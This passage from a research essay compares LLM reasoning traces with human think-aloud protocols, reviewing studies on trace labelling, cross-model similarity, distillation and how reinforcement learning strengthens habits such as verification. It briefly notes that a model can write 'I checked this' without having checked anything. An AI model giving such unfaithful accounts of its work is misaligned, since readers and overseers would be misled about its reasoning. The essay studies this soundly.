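In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) directly compared transcripts of people thinking aloud with AI reasoning traces. They wrote 30 problems that required no specialist knowledge. Ten were mathematical or scientific problems told as stories, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten asked for an analysis of a complicated case with no single right answer. They recruited 240 people online to think aloud while solving some of the problems, and obtained 1,346 usable transcripts. They also collected 450 traces, one per problem from each of 15 models.

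GPT-4.1 then scored every transcript and trace for 28 elements of reasoning, giving each element 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. The elements came from research in cognitive science and belonged to four groups:

| Group | Number of elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence, building complex ideas from simpler ones |
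| Control of one's own reasoning | 5 | Choosing a strategy, managing goals, assessing one's own knowledge |
| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | By sequence, by hierarchy, by cause and effect |
| Operations | 12 | Verification, splitting up a problem, working forward from known facts, backtracking |

The models' traces tended to be longer, and longer texts contain more elements, so Kargupta and colleagues adjusted the scores for length. After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were still more common in the models' traces. People more often considered their circumstances and assessed their own knowledge and abilities. One problem asked the solver to imagine feeling hurt by a close friend who took a day or two to answer messages. One participant thought about why timely replies mattered to them. The model Olmo-3-7B reached a similar diagnosis, a mismatch in communication styles, but began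 by breaking down "the situation the user described", as if someone else had the problem.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. This is only weak evidence that people and models solve problems in the same way, because several of the elements are very general. Almost any competent essay would score well for logical coherence and orderly steps, however its author reached the conclusion.

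The elements associated with correct answers are more informative. For both people and models, these included working forward from known facts, concentrating on relevant details and splitting up the problem. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that this overlap could reflect what any reasoner has to do to solve the problems. To test whether models could use such patterns, they turned those typical of successful model traces into instructions. Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points for the five most capable models and fell by 3.6 for the five least capable. So the patterns seem to help models that can carry them out, although the instructions also contained practical advice for each type of problem, which may account for some of the gain.

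Logical coherence was much more closely tied to success in people than in models. People's correct transcripts scored 0.79 points higher for coherence than their incorrect ones, while for models the difference was only 0.17. A person who is going wrong tends to sound confused, and some said outright that they were bad at this type of problem. A model's trace usually remained coherent even when its answer was wrong, as we would expect if models had learned to write orderly text independently of whether they could solve the problem. Models' failed traces did contain less checking, with an average verification score of 0.21 compared with 0.79 in successful ones, so a reader might learn more from whether a model checked its work than from how orderly the trace is.

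The differences were largest when the problems became more open-ended. This table shows how average scores changed between the story problems and the case analyses.

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking a particular step | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation, or judging whether the reasoning is on track | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
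| Assessing one's own knowledge and abilities | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Some decline in checking is understandable, because a model can recalculate a sum but can't check a recommendation about a complicated case as easily. But people given the same problems kept monitoring their reasoning almost as much as before, so the problems alone can't explain the models' decline. Kargupta and colleagues connect it with the models' training, which rewards answers that a program can verify. The pattern fits a functional convention, because the models check their work mainly where checking would have earned them a reward.

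The comparison has limits. The people spoke while the models wrote, and people thinking aloud don't mention steps that have become automatic with practice. This could explain part of the models' higher scores. The participants weren't experts, and 836 of their 1,346 answers were wrong, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with skilled human solvers. At least nine of the 15 models learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, directly or through an earlier model they were built on, which makes the likeness among the models less surprising. One language model assigned all the scores, so the results would have been affected if it recognised elements more easily in other models' prose.

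### Is a trace more like a report or a protocol?

A reasoning trace resembles a think-aloud protocol because the model writes it before answering and leaves its mistakes in. The cinema trace includes the wrong total, 158, which a textbook solution would leave out. But its prose is more like a report's. "I'll find the total first and then subtract the broken ones" is a complete sentence that any reader could follow, unlike the fragments "one forty four" and "let's see".

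A model writing a reasoning trace may be most like a person who explains their thinking while they work. Such a person speaks in an orderly way, corrects themselves for clarity and often solves the problem better as a result. When people merely think aloud, their words are largely a by-product, so their accuracy hardly changes if they stop talking. But a model that stops writing loses stored results and many passes through its network. Producing a trace changes how well the model performs, so by Ericsson and Simon's standard the trace is not a neutral recording.

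The answer matters because each kind of text misleads its readers in a different way. The main weakness of a protocol is that the speaker leaves out steps. In a report, the author may have rearranged the steps or supplied the reasons afterwards. When someone explains their work while doing it, the words can affect the result, but some of them may be there only because good explanations usually include them.

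Different sentences in the same trace therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The cinema trace shows that the model had the number 168 available when it wrote the subtraction. "Wait, that looks too small" is a claim that the size of the number caused the recalculation. Maier's participants sincerely made claims of this kind and were wrong, and a model trained on human explanations has had many chances to learn which causes sound plausible. Ericsson and Simon's advice about subgoals also applies here. A model can write "I checked this" without having checked anything, but a second calculation written out by a different method gives the reader something to verify.

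Ericsson and Simon base their confidence in protocols on a theory of human memory that they and others have tested in many experiments. There is no comparable reason to assume that a model has thoughts in something like words and simply writes them down. Psychologists also compare what people say with independent evidence, such as where they look and which moves they make. Kargupta and colleagues propose a similar test for models, in which researchers would change the result of a checking step in a trace and see whether the final answer also changes.

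## How similar are the reasoning traces of different models?

On hard mathematics problems, reasoning traces from different developers' models contain almost the same proportions of analysis, calculation, exploration and checking. Yet a program can usually identify which model wrote a given trace. Both findings come from studies that label each step in a trace and compare the totals.

Such measurements can help show whether the shape of a trace varies with the task, whether it varies with the model's ancestry, and whether the usual parts appear on problems that need little reasoning. These are three of the five tests that distinguish between the rival explanations. The other two, which involve corrupted content and internal states, require experiments on the model itself.

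### Three ways to label a trace

ReasoningFlow, a scheme by Jinu Lee and colleagues, turns a trace into a graph. Each step is a sentence or part of one, and each link joins an earlier step to a later one. For example, an "execute" link joins a plan to the step that carries it out, and a "verify" link joins a result to the plan to check it. The human annotators agreed even more closely on the links than on the steps, with an agreement score of 0.92 for the links.

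ThinkARM, a scheme by Li and colleagues, gives each sentence one of eight labels. Six are Schoenfeld's episodes, and the other two are "monitor", for brief remarks such as "Hmm" or "Let me think", and "answer".

ReasonOps, by Daniel Lee, derives its categories from the traces rather than starting with a list. It keeps a three-word sentence opening, such as "let me check", if it consists entirely of common words and occurs in at least 100 traces and three sets of problems. This leaves 5,464 phrases. A small language model converts each phrase into numbers that represent its meaning, and a clustering program sorts the phrases into groups. A sentence that opens with none of these phrases counts as a continuation of the one before.

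The three schemes would probably label these sentences from the cinema trace as follows.

| Sentence | ReasoningFlow | ThinkARM | ReasonOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question asks how many seats still work in 14 rows of 12 if 9 are broken. | Restatement | Read | Grounding |
| 14 times 12 is 158. | Reasoning | Implement | No label of its own |
| Wait, that looks too small. | Reflection | Verify | Backtracking |
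| The answer is 159 seats. | Conclusion | Answer | Inferring |

The studies also differ in size and subject matter.

| | ReasoningFlow | ThinkARM | ReasonOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,260 | 1,500, containing 410,991 sentences | 44,662 |
| Models | 5, of which 3 are reasoning models | 15, of which 7 are reasoning models with visible traces | 12 reasoning models |
| Problems | Competition mathematics, graduate-level science, debate questions | 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems | 8 sets, including mathematics, science, coding and common sense |
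| Labeller | Google's Gemini models | OpenAI's GPT-5 | A program that matches opening words |

### Measuring the distance between two models

Lee and colleagues compared models by counting how often each combination of two steps and the link between them occurred. In the cinema trace, the doubt follows the wrong total, so a "negative" link joins a piece of reasoning to a reflection. They then divided each count by the total number of combinations to get a profile of the model, a list of proportions that add up to 1.

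They then compared profiles with a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It takes the average of two profiles, works out how far each profile is from that average, and averages the two results:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Suppose one model spends 50% of its steps calculating, 30% checking and 20% planning, while another spends 40%, 40% and 20%. The average profile is (0.45, 0.35, 0.2). For the first model, the terms are 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.45) = 0.076 for calculating, 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.35) = −0.067 for checking, and 0 for planning, where the models don't differ. They add up to about 0.009. The second model's terms also add up to about 0.009. The divergence is the average of the two sums, or about 0.009 bits. If the second model instead spent 20% of its steps calculating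 and 60% checking, the divergence would be 0.085 bits.

The divergence is also the average amount of information that a single step gives about which model wrote it, if the two models are equally likely to be chosen. It is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 bit if every step identifies its model.

The divergence was 0.010 between two reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.083 between the companies' corresponding ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3. This is roughly the difference between moving 10% and moving 30% of the steps in the example. Lee and colleagues don't say which logarithm they used, but the choice affects both numbers by the same factor. So the two companies' models became more alike in structure when they became reasoning models, although they started from different base models.

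The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Lee and colleagues call the ordinary models "base" models, but Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-32B to follow instructions, so part of the 0.083 may reflect different house styles for answering questions. Ordinary responses are also much shorter than reasoning traces. A profile based on fewer steps contains more random variation, which raises the divergence even between models with the same underlying habits.

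### How models divide their effort

Li and colleagues measured the share of tokens in each kind of episode on the olympiad problems. The table below gives the four largest categories for most of the models.

| Model | Analyse | Implement | Explore | Verify | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% | 9,250 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% | 9,897 |
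| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26% | 36% | 12% | 12% | 8,831 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 25% | 36% | 11% | 11% | 9,598 |
| QwQ-32B | 25% | 36% | 14% | 11% | 12,504 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 28% | 38% | 12% | 9% | 9,957 |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning on | 26% | 37% | 12% | 11% | 12,931 |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning off | 13% | 66% | 1% | 3% | 2,649 |
| Phi-4 | 16% | 64% | 0% | 4% | 1,316 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 41% | 3% | 5% | 690 |

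One way to compare two rows is to measure the share of one model's tokens that would have to change category to match the other model's profile. Across all eight categories, this share is at most about 7% for any two of the seven reasoning models, but 33% for Qwen-3-32B with reasoning on and off. Qwen's reasoning profile is therefore much more like those of other companies' reasoning models than like that of its own ordinary responses. With reasoning on, it also used more tokens in nearly every category, including almost three times as many for carrying out calculations and nearly 60 times as many for exploring.

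The order of the episodes is similar too. Li and colleagues divided each response into 25 equal parts and plotted where each kind of episode occurred. They found that, across the reasoning models, reading, analysis and planning were most common early on, calculation peaked in the middle, and checking increased towards the end. Monitoring was most common near the beginning and the end. They call this pattern a "cognitive heartbeat".

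This is weaker evidence of a shared method than it may seem. Li and colleagues scaled each curve separately, so the curve shows when a model checks its work but not how much. A model that uses 1% of its tokens for checking could have the same curve as one that uses 50%. Some of the order is also unavoidable, because a model can't check a result before it has one. Finally, GPT-5 labelled the traces using instructions that describe reading as usually the initial phase, which may have encouraged it to find reading there.

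### Does the shape follow the task?

ReasoningFlow's profiles grouped by task more than by model. Lee and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the profiles along the two directions in which they varied most, which accounted for 61% of the variation. The main clusters were the three sets of problems. In debates, models often moved from one plan straight to the next, because they were listing arguments. In competition mathematics, they produced longer chains of inferences. On science questions, they more often reached a conclusion again and found that it agreed with an earlier one.

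The frequency of other labels also varies with the task. In ReasonOps, hypothesising and qualifying were most common on difficult multiple-choice questions, while stating requirements was common in coding. Li and colleagues found that even within mathematics, checking took up 20% of the text on geometry problems but 11% in applied mathematics. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) compares four programming tasks, including repairing code and predicting what it will do. Traces for all four began with understanding the problem, then followed a workflow that depended on the task. Models differed mainly in how much they repeated themselves and how scattered their steps were.

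In most of these results, the same parts appear across tasks, but their proportions vary with the task. We would expect this from a functional convention, but it is also compatible with the view that the problems themselves require these operations, as long as different problems have overlapping requirements.

Easy problems better distinguish between the two explanations. Li and colleagues gave 50 school-level word problems to four models. Qwen-3-32B spent 56% of its tokens checking its work with reasoning on, but did no checking or exploring with reasoning off. DeepSeek-R1 spent only 8% of its tokens on checking and 22% on reading the problem. For the two reasoning models' profiles to match, 50% of tokens would have had to change category on the school problems, compared with about 6% on the olympiad problems.

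Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen checks proportionally more when the calculation is simple. But the calculation was equally simple for DeepSeek-R1, so this can't explain the difference between the two. Their traces should have stayed similar if the problems alone determined the shape of a trace, or if both models had learned one fixed genre. Instead, each model seems to have its own tendencies, which are visible on easy problems and mostly hidden on hard ones. This comparison covers only two reasoning models on 50 problems, so it is unclear whether others diverge in the same way.

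### How models can share moves and still be recognisable

The phrases in ReasonOps fell into seven groups, which Lee calls operators.

| Operator | Typical openings | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | let me think, let me check | Starts a new piece of work |
| Grounding | I need to, the question is | Refers back to the facts or the goal |
| Constraining | we need to, so we need | States what a solution requires |
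| Inferring | so the answer, thus final answer | Draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesising | alternatively perhaps, for example if | Considers a possibility |
| Qualifying | hmm, but the problem | Raises a complication |
| Backtracking | wait, wait no | Signals a possible error |

All seven groups of phrases occurred in every model and every set of problems. Lee takes this as a sign that extended reasoning converges on a common vocabulary. But a clustering program assigns every phrase to some group, however poorly it fits, and these groups are very broad. Almost anyone who works through a problem at length in English will mention conclusions, possibilities and complications. To show that the vocabulary is distinctive of reasoning models, researchers would have to apply the same method to other text, such as forum answers or transcripts of people thinking aloud.

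The models used the operators in different amounts. For instance, the Claude models and Grok-3-Mini did a lot of grounding, and Moonshot's Kimi models did a lot of constraining. Lee's classifier used 117 measurements of the operators and their order, along with the vocabulary of the sentence openings. It correctly identified which of the 12 models wrote a trace 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Its AUC was 0.987, which means that given one trace by a particular model and one by another, it will nearly always rate the first as more likely to be that model's.

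Models with nearly identical profiles can still be easy to tell apart, because small differences add up over a long text. Imagine two models that express doubt equally often and for the same purpose. One begins 60% of its doubts with "Wait" and 40% with "Hmm", and the other does the reverse. The divergence between them is only 0.029 bits, so you can infer very little from a single doubt about which model wrote it. But if a trace contains 100 doubts, and the model chooses each opening independently, you can identify the model about 98% of the time by checking which word is more common.

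Wording is unlikely to be the only difference. Lee doesn't report how well the classifier would do without the vocabulary, so it isn't clear how much the arrangement of the moves contributes. In *Your thoughts tell who you are*, by Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), a language model read traces from two reasoning models and described how they differed. Across 12 open models, these descriptions could be used to identify, with 80% to 100% accuracy, which model had written a trace. When Chen and colleagues made smaller Qwen3 models reason more like the largest one, the smaller models' accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 3.3 to 5.7 percent. So some differences between models' traces seem to affect whether a model gets the right answer, which would make them more than style in Biber and Conrad's sense.

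### Do models with shared ancestry write alike?

Li and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer the structure of reasoning as well as answers, because the R1-Distill models divide their tokens among categories much as their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, does. If distillation caused this similarity, the R1-Distill models should be closer to R1 than other companies' models are, but the published percentages don't show this. The third column below gives the share of tokens that would have to change category to match R1's percentages.

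The last column does the same with results from Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos's *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026). They labelled each reasoning step with one of six levels of thinking from a scheme teachers use: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating.

| Model | Released as a student of R1? | Distance from R1 in ThinkARM | Distance from R1 in Bloom's taxonomy |
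|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 7% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 6% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | Not included | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 7% | Not included |
| QwQ-32B | No | 7% | Not included |
| Qwen-3-32B | No | 6% | Not included |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | No | Not included | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No | Not included | 6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | No | 5% | 17% |

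Under ThinkARM's labels, the students are no closer to R1 than the other models. Under Bloom's taxonomy, two of the three students are further from R1 than either Qwen3 model is, because they spend more of their steps applying procedures and fewer evaluating. So the broad division of effort does not seem to depend much on the teacher model.

Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, is the closest to R1 in ThinkARM and the furthest from it in the study by Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, who labelled 28% of its steps as remembering, compared with 12% for R1. Their scheme counts both repeating the question and recalling a theorem as remembering. ThinkARM counts repeating the question as reading and recalling a theorem as analysis, so its large analysis category could hide a habit of recalling facts. How similar two models appear therefore depends on which distinctions the researchers draw. The problems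 were also different, and mostly at school level. The developers' recommended settings for Phi-4-Reasoning include detailed instructions, which may also have shaped what it wrote.

Ancestry matters much more for the features that identify a model. Lee's classifier mistook 41% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's traces for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's, and 29% of the Qwen model's traces for the Llama model's. It rarely confused models from different developers. DeepSeek trained both models on R1's outputs but built them on base models from different companies, Meta and Alibaba. Their writing style apparently comes more from R1 than from their base models.

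A model's ancestry may also influence the order of its reasoning steps in programming. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly identical patterns, and that QwQ-32B, an earlier model by the same developers, was broadly similar. These models cycled back to earlier stages, while DeepSeek-R1-7B moved through the stages more linearly and often skipped the code-writing stage. The study attributes the difference to the reasoning traces used in training.

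Together, these results are closest to what we would expect from a functional convention, where ancestry affects wording and layout more than the steps that lead to success. They could also fit the view that the steps are necessary to solve the problems, if all the differences that follow ancestry are only style, but the coding result makes this harder to argue. A learned genre could explain the results too, if all the models, including those with no known shared teacher, learned the main steps from the same public texts. None of these comparisons includes a model that certainly had no access to such texts.

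### How far can the labels be trusted?

ReasoningFlow and ThinkARM use fixed lists of labels, so they miss any difference between models that the labels don't cover. The evidence for the labels can also be partly circular. Li and colleagues found that different kinds of episode use different words, with "maybe" typical of exploring and "wrong" typical of verifying, and they took this as a sign that the categories are real. Some of this difference was bound to appear, because their instructions to the labeller list "Maybe we can try..." as a sign of exploring and "Did I make a mistake?" as a sign of verifying.

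Broader labels would not solve the problem. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators gave each whole trace a single label for its style of reasoning, such as formal, everyday or mixed. They often disagreed, mainly about whether a trace was formal or mixed. People seem to agree more readily about the function of a sentence than about what kind of text a long trace is.

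Language models did most of the labelling, and they made mistakes. GPT-5 chose the same label as people for 86% of 7,067 sentences. Its most common error was to label analysis as calculation. Gemini was good at labelling ReasoningFlow's steps but much worse at labelling its links, scoring 0.65 out of 1 against links that people had drawn. It scored 0.87 against its own links after a person had corrected them, but people who are correcting a draft tend to leave doubtful cases alone. ReasoningFlow's profiles depend on the links as well as the steps, so if Gemini tends to mark the same links in every trace, the models will look more alike than they are.

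One way to test for this is to repeat the analysis with a different labeller. Lee and colleagues did so for two of their other results, using GPT-5.1 to label DeepSeek-R1's traces on competition mathematics. The share of errors that played no part in reaching an answer hardly changed, at 89.3% with Gemini and 89.7% with GPT-5.1. The share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. Large patterns may therefore depend less on the labeller than small percentages do. They didn't repeat the comparison between models, so it is unclear how much the divergence of 0.010 would change with a different labeller.

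ReasonOps avoids most of this by using only the openings of sentences, but an opening can be misleading. In a published example, the program labels "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" as hypothesising, although the sentence draws a firm conclusion. Lee gave three language models the names and descriptions of the operators and had them label new passages, which they could see in full. They chose the same operator as the program for 70% to 76% of the passages, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

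A single similarity score can also hide differences in the order of steps. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the traces a model writes when asked the same question in different languages. The traces could be very similar overall even when their steps differed or came in a different order, and this also happened with pairs of English traces. ReasoningFlow's profiles have a similar weakness, because they count links without recording where each one occurs in the trace.

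The traces of a single model can vary a lot too. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) mapped the claims in two traces that Qwen3 235B wrote for the same logic puzzle. Both reached the solution, but one followed a focused line of deduction while the other contained many loosely connected claims. ReasoningFlow has only one trace per problem from each model, so it can't show how much two sets of DeepSeek-R1 traces would differ from each other. Knowing that would make the divergence between QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 easier to interpret.

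Some of the models in these studies are related, so there are fewer independent cases than models. ThinkARM's seven visible reasoning models come from three developers, and four of them are DeepSeek-R1 and three models distilled from it. The distilled models are built on Alibaba's base models, so they are also related to the Qwen models. ReasoningFlow has three reasoning models from three developers, but Lee and colleagues describe the data used to turn them into reasoning models only as "potentially non-overlapping". ReasonOps covers six developers, the most of the three studies.

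The most capable models are largely missing, because their developers don't release the full traces. ThinkARM includes OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only their final answers. Exploring made up at most 1% of the tokens in these answers, so they looked much like the responses of ordinary models. But the answers don't show how much exploring came before them. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that frontier models differ mainly in how much of their reasoning they write out, not in which operations they perform.

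ReasonOps includes two Claude models and treats the text Anthropic returned as their raw reasoning, although it may have been a summary written by another model. The classifier often confused the two Claude models with each other, and it may have learned to recognise partly the summariser's style.

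## Where did the shared structure come from?

Much of the shared structure probably came from human-written text, since some models already check their work and change course before anyone trains them to reason. Reinforcement learning then makes these habits more common where they lead to correct answers. Distillation copies habits from one model to another, including some that don't help.

### What base models can already do

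*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) looked for four habits in base models: checking a result, backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails), setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the goal. The paper used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Before any reasoning training, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four habits much more often than Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Even the far larger Llama-3.1-70B did little backtracking.

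Gandhi and colleagues found little checking or backtracking in 200,000 documents sampled from two public collections of mathematical text, the most obvious source of these habits. This fits Medawar's complaint that people publish tidy accounts of their work, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human solutions often leave out reflection and verification. Base models may therefore learn these habits from a small share of their training text. That share may not all be human-written, since DeepSeek's training data included answers from OpenAI models.

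Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's skill its base model already has. They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 groups by the model's activations. For each group, they then looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the base model's activations to push it towards that kind of step. Finally, they had the base model write solutions to problems while the reasoning model ran alongside. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add.

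If the base model already has the necessary abilities, this hybrid should close much of the gap between the two models:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

The clearest comparison is between three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. These are their scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
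|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation of examples, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of problems, the hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average for four models trained only by reinforcement learning. For four distilled models, the published results average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues give a figure of 11%, which includes QwQ-32B. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation adds or changes abilities.

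Their controls support the first half of this conclusion. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids needed steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and steering with random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base model alone. But all four of these models were trained from Qwen2.5 base models, the family in which Gandhi and colleagues found strong starting habits, so the result may not hold for other families. The second half is less secure because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the low recovery for distilled models could mean that their method failed to find the right vectors.

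A base model may also contain representations that support a reasoning habit without showing the habit itself. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector, computed from a base model's activations, that reliably triggered backtracking in the corresponding reasoning model but not in the base model. The study suggests that the vector may represent something more abstract than backtracking, which only the reasoning model uses to change course.

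### How a reward for answers can change the form of a trace

An outcome reward can make a kind of sentence more common without directly depending on it. Suppose a base model checks its result in 10% of its attempts, and gets 60% of those attempts right but only 40% of the others. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 include a check, and 60 of those are right. Of the other 900, 360 are right. So 60 of the 420 right attempts, or 14%, include a check. Training makes right attempts more likely, which makes checks more likely too.

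Imagine that each round of training simply reproduced the mix found among the right attempts. If $q$ is the share of attempts with a check, $a$ is the success rate with a check and $b$ is the success rate without one, the new share $q'$ satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

In the example, $a/b$ is 1.5, so over six rounds the share rises from 10% to 14%, 20%, 27%, 36%, 46% and 56%. Real training changes a model more gradually, but in the same direction. If the base model never checks, $q$ is 0 and stays there. If checking makes no difference to success, $a$ equals $b$ and the share changes only by chance.

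A word can become more common during training without helping, because it appears in steps that do help. Suppose the model opens half of its checks with "Wait" and never uses the word elsewhere. The share of attempts containing "Wait" will then rise from 5% to 28% in six rounds, even if checks work equally well without it. A plot would show the word and the model's scores rising together, and a reader might conclude that the word caused the higher scores.

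Training can also reinforce a useless phrase that happens to occur in a few successful attempts. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then keeps wearing them. Because the same network writes every trace, a habit that training strengthens on hard problems may also appear on easy ones, where it has no use.

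### Why starting habits matter

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. In the formula, Llama had a very small $q$ for the habits that would have helped it.

To test this explanation, they trained Llama on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as Qwen. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens gave no benefit like this, so Llama needed more than extra room to compute. Traces that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, which is further evidence that a model can learn a useful form from examples with faulty content.

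When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and checking more common, and subgoals and working backwards less common. Countdown rewards trial and error, so this looks like adaptation to the task. But when the examples paired either of the declining habits with backtracking alone, that habit persisted. The final mix of habits therefore depended on the starting mix as well as on the puzzle, which is hard to explain if the problem alone determines the steps.

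The habits can also come from more general text. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained the four habits and others that mostly lacked them. They had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, then trained one version of Llama on each set. Only the version trained on the pages with the habits later matched Qwen. Since Qwen had rewritten both sets, Llama's improvement can't have come merely from imitating Qwen's prose.

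Later in its training, the original Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found a solution. At least on this puzzle, then, the comments were a convention the model could drop. However, the experiments used small models and a single puzzle, and written comments may help more on harder problems.

### From R1-Zero to R1

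R1-Zero came to reflect, verify and explore alternatives without any example traces to imitate. DeepSeek tracked ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "check" and "wait", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

DeepSeek presents this as the model developing new ways to reason. But at step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, to 65,536 tokens, and the traces became much longer. A longer trace will contain more reflective words even if the model reflects at the same rate. R1-Zero's base model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and its prompt described an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" before answering. A model that had learned how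 people write when they think on paper would have been able to predict, to some extent, what kind of text should follow that prompt.

DeepSeek also used R1-Zero to make R1's readable starting examples. It generated several traces per problem, kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, and had people and another model rewrite them. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek made this change because users find a first-person trace more engaging, but it warns that the style may lead them to trust the model too much.

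DeepSeek kept selecting for form after that. For a later stage of training, it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples and discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For tasks such as creative writing, it asked the model that wrote the examples to begin each trace by working out who the user was and what they needed, so in those traces, at least, the opening step came directly from DeepSeek's instructions.

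The readable style was not what made the model good at mathematics. The table shows scores on two mathematics competitions at successive stages.

| Stage | American competition (AIME 2024) | Chinese competition (CNMO 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% |
| R1 after the readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| R1 after its first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% |

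DeepSeek attributes the initial drop to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of it, but the final model still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese competition.

DeepSeek also trained R1's wording directly. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model first trained on the same readable examples as R1. The model increasingly mixed languages without the reward but kept to one language with it. The reward left the model's mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered its coding scores.

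### What students take from their teachers

Under ThinkARM's labels, models distilled from R1 were no more similar to R1 than other companies' models were, but those labels compare only the broad division of effort. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced individual sentences instead. They gave distilled models new questions, then measured how probable each sentence in the answers was according to the distilled model, its teacher and the same model before distillation.

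For each sentence, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the sentence scores the cube root of their product, which is 0.6. If the original student scores the same sentence at only 0.1, it probably comes from the teacher. Liu and colleagues sorted sentences into four types:

| Type | Pattern of probabilities |
|---|---|
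| Teacher | Much higher for the teacher than for the original student |
| Student | Much higher for the original student than for the teacher |
| Shared | Similar for all three models |
| Boosted | Similar for teacher and original student, but different, usually higher, after distillation |

On average, teacher and boosted sentences made up more than 70% of the total. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a trace, where the models analysed the question and planned, so students may get much of the familiar opening from their teachers. Part of this effect is trivial, because the original students had never learned to write the marker that opens a trace, but Liu and colleagues found that the marker's influence faded after a few sentences.

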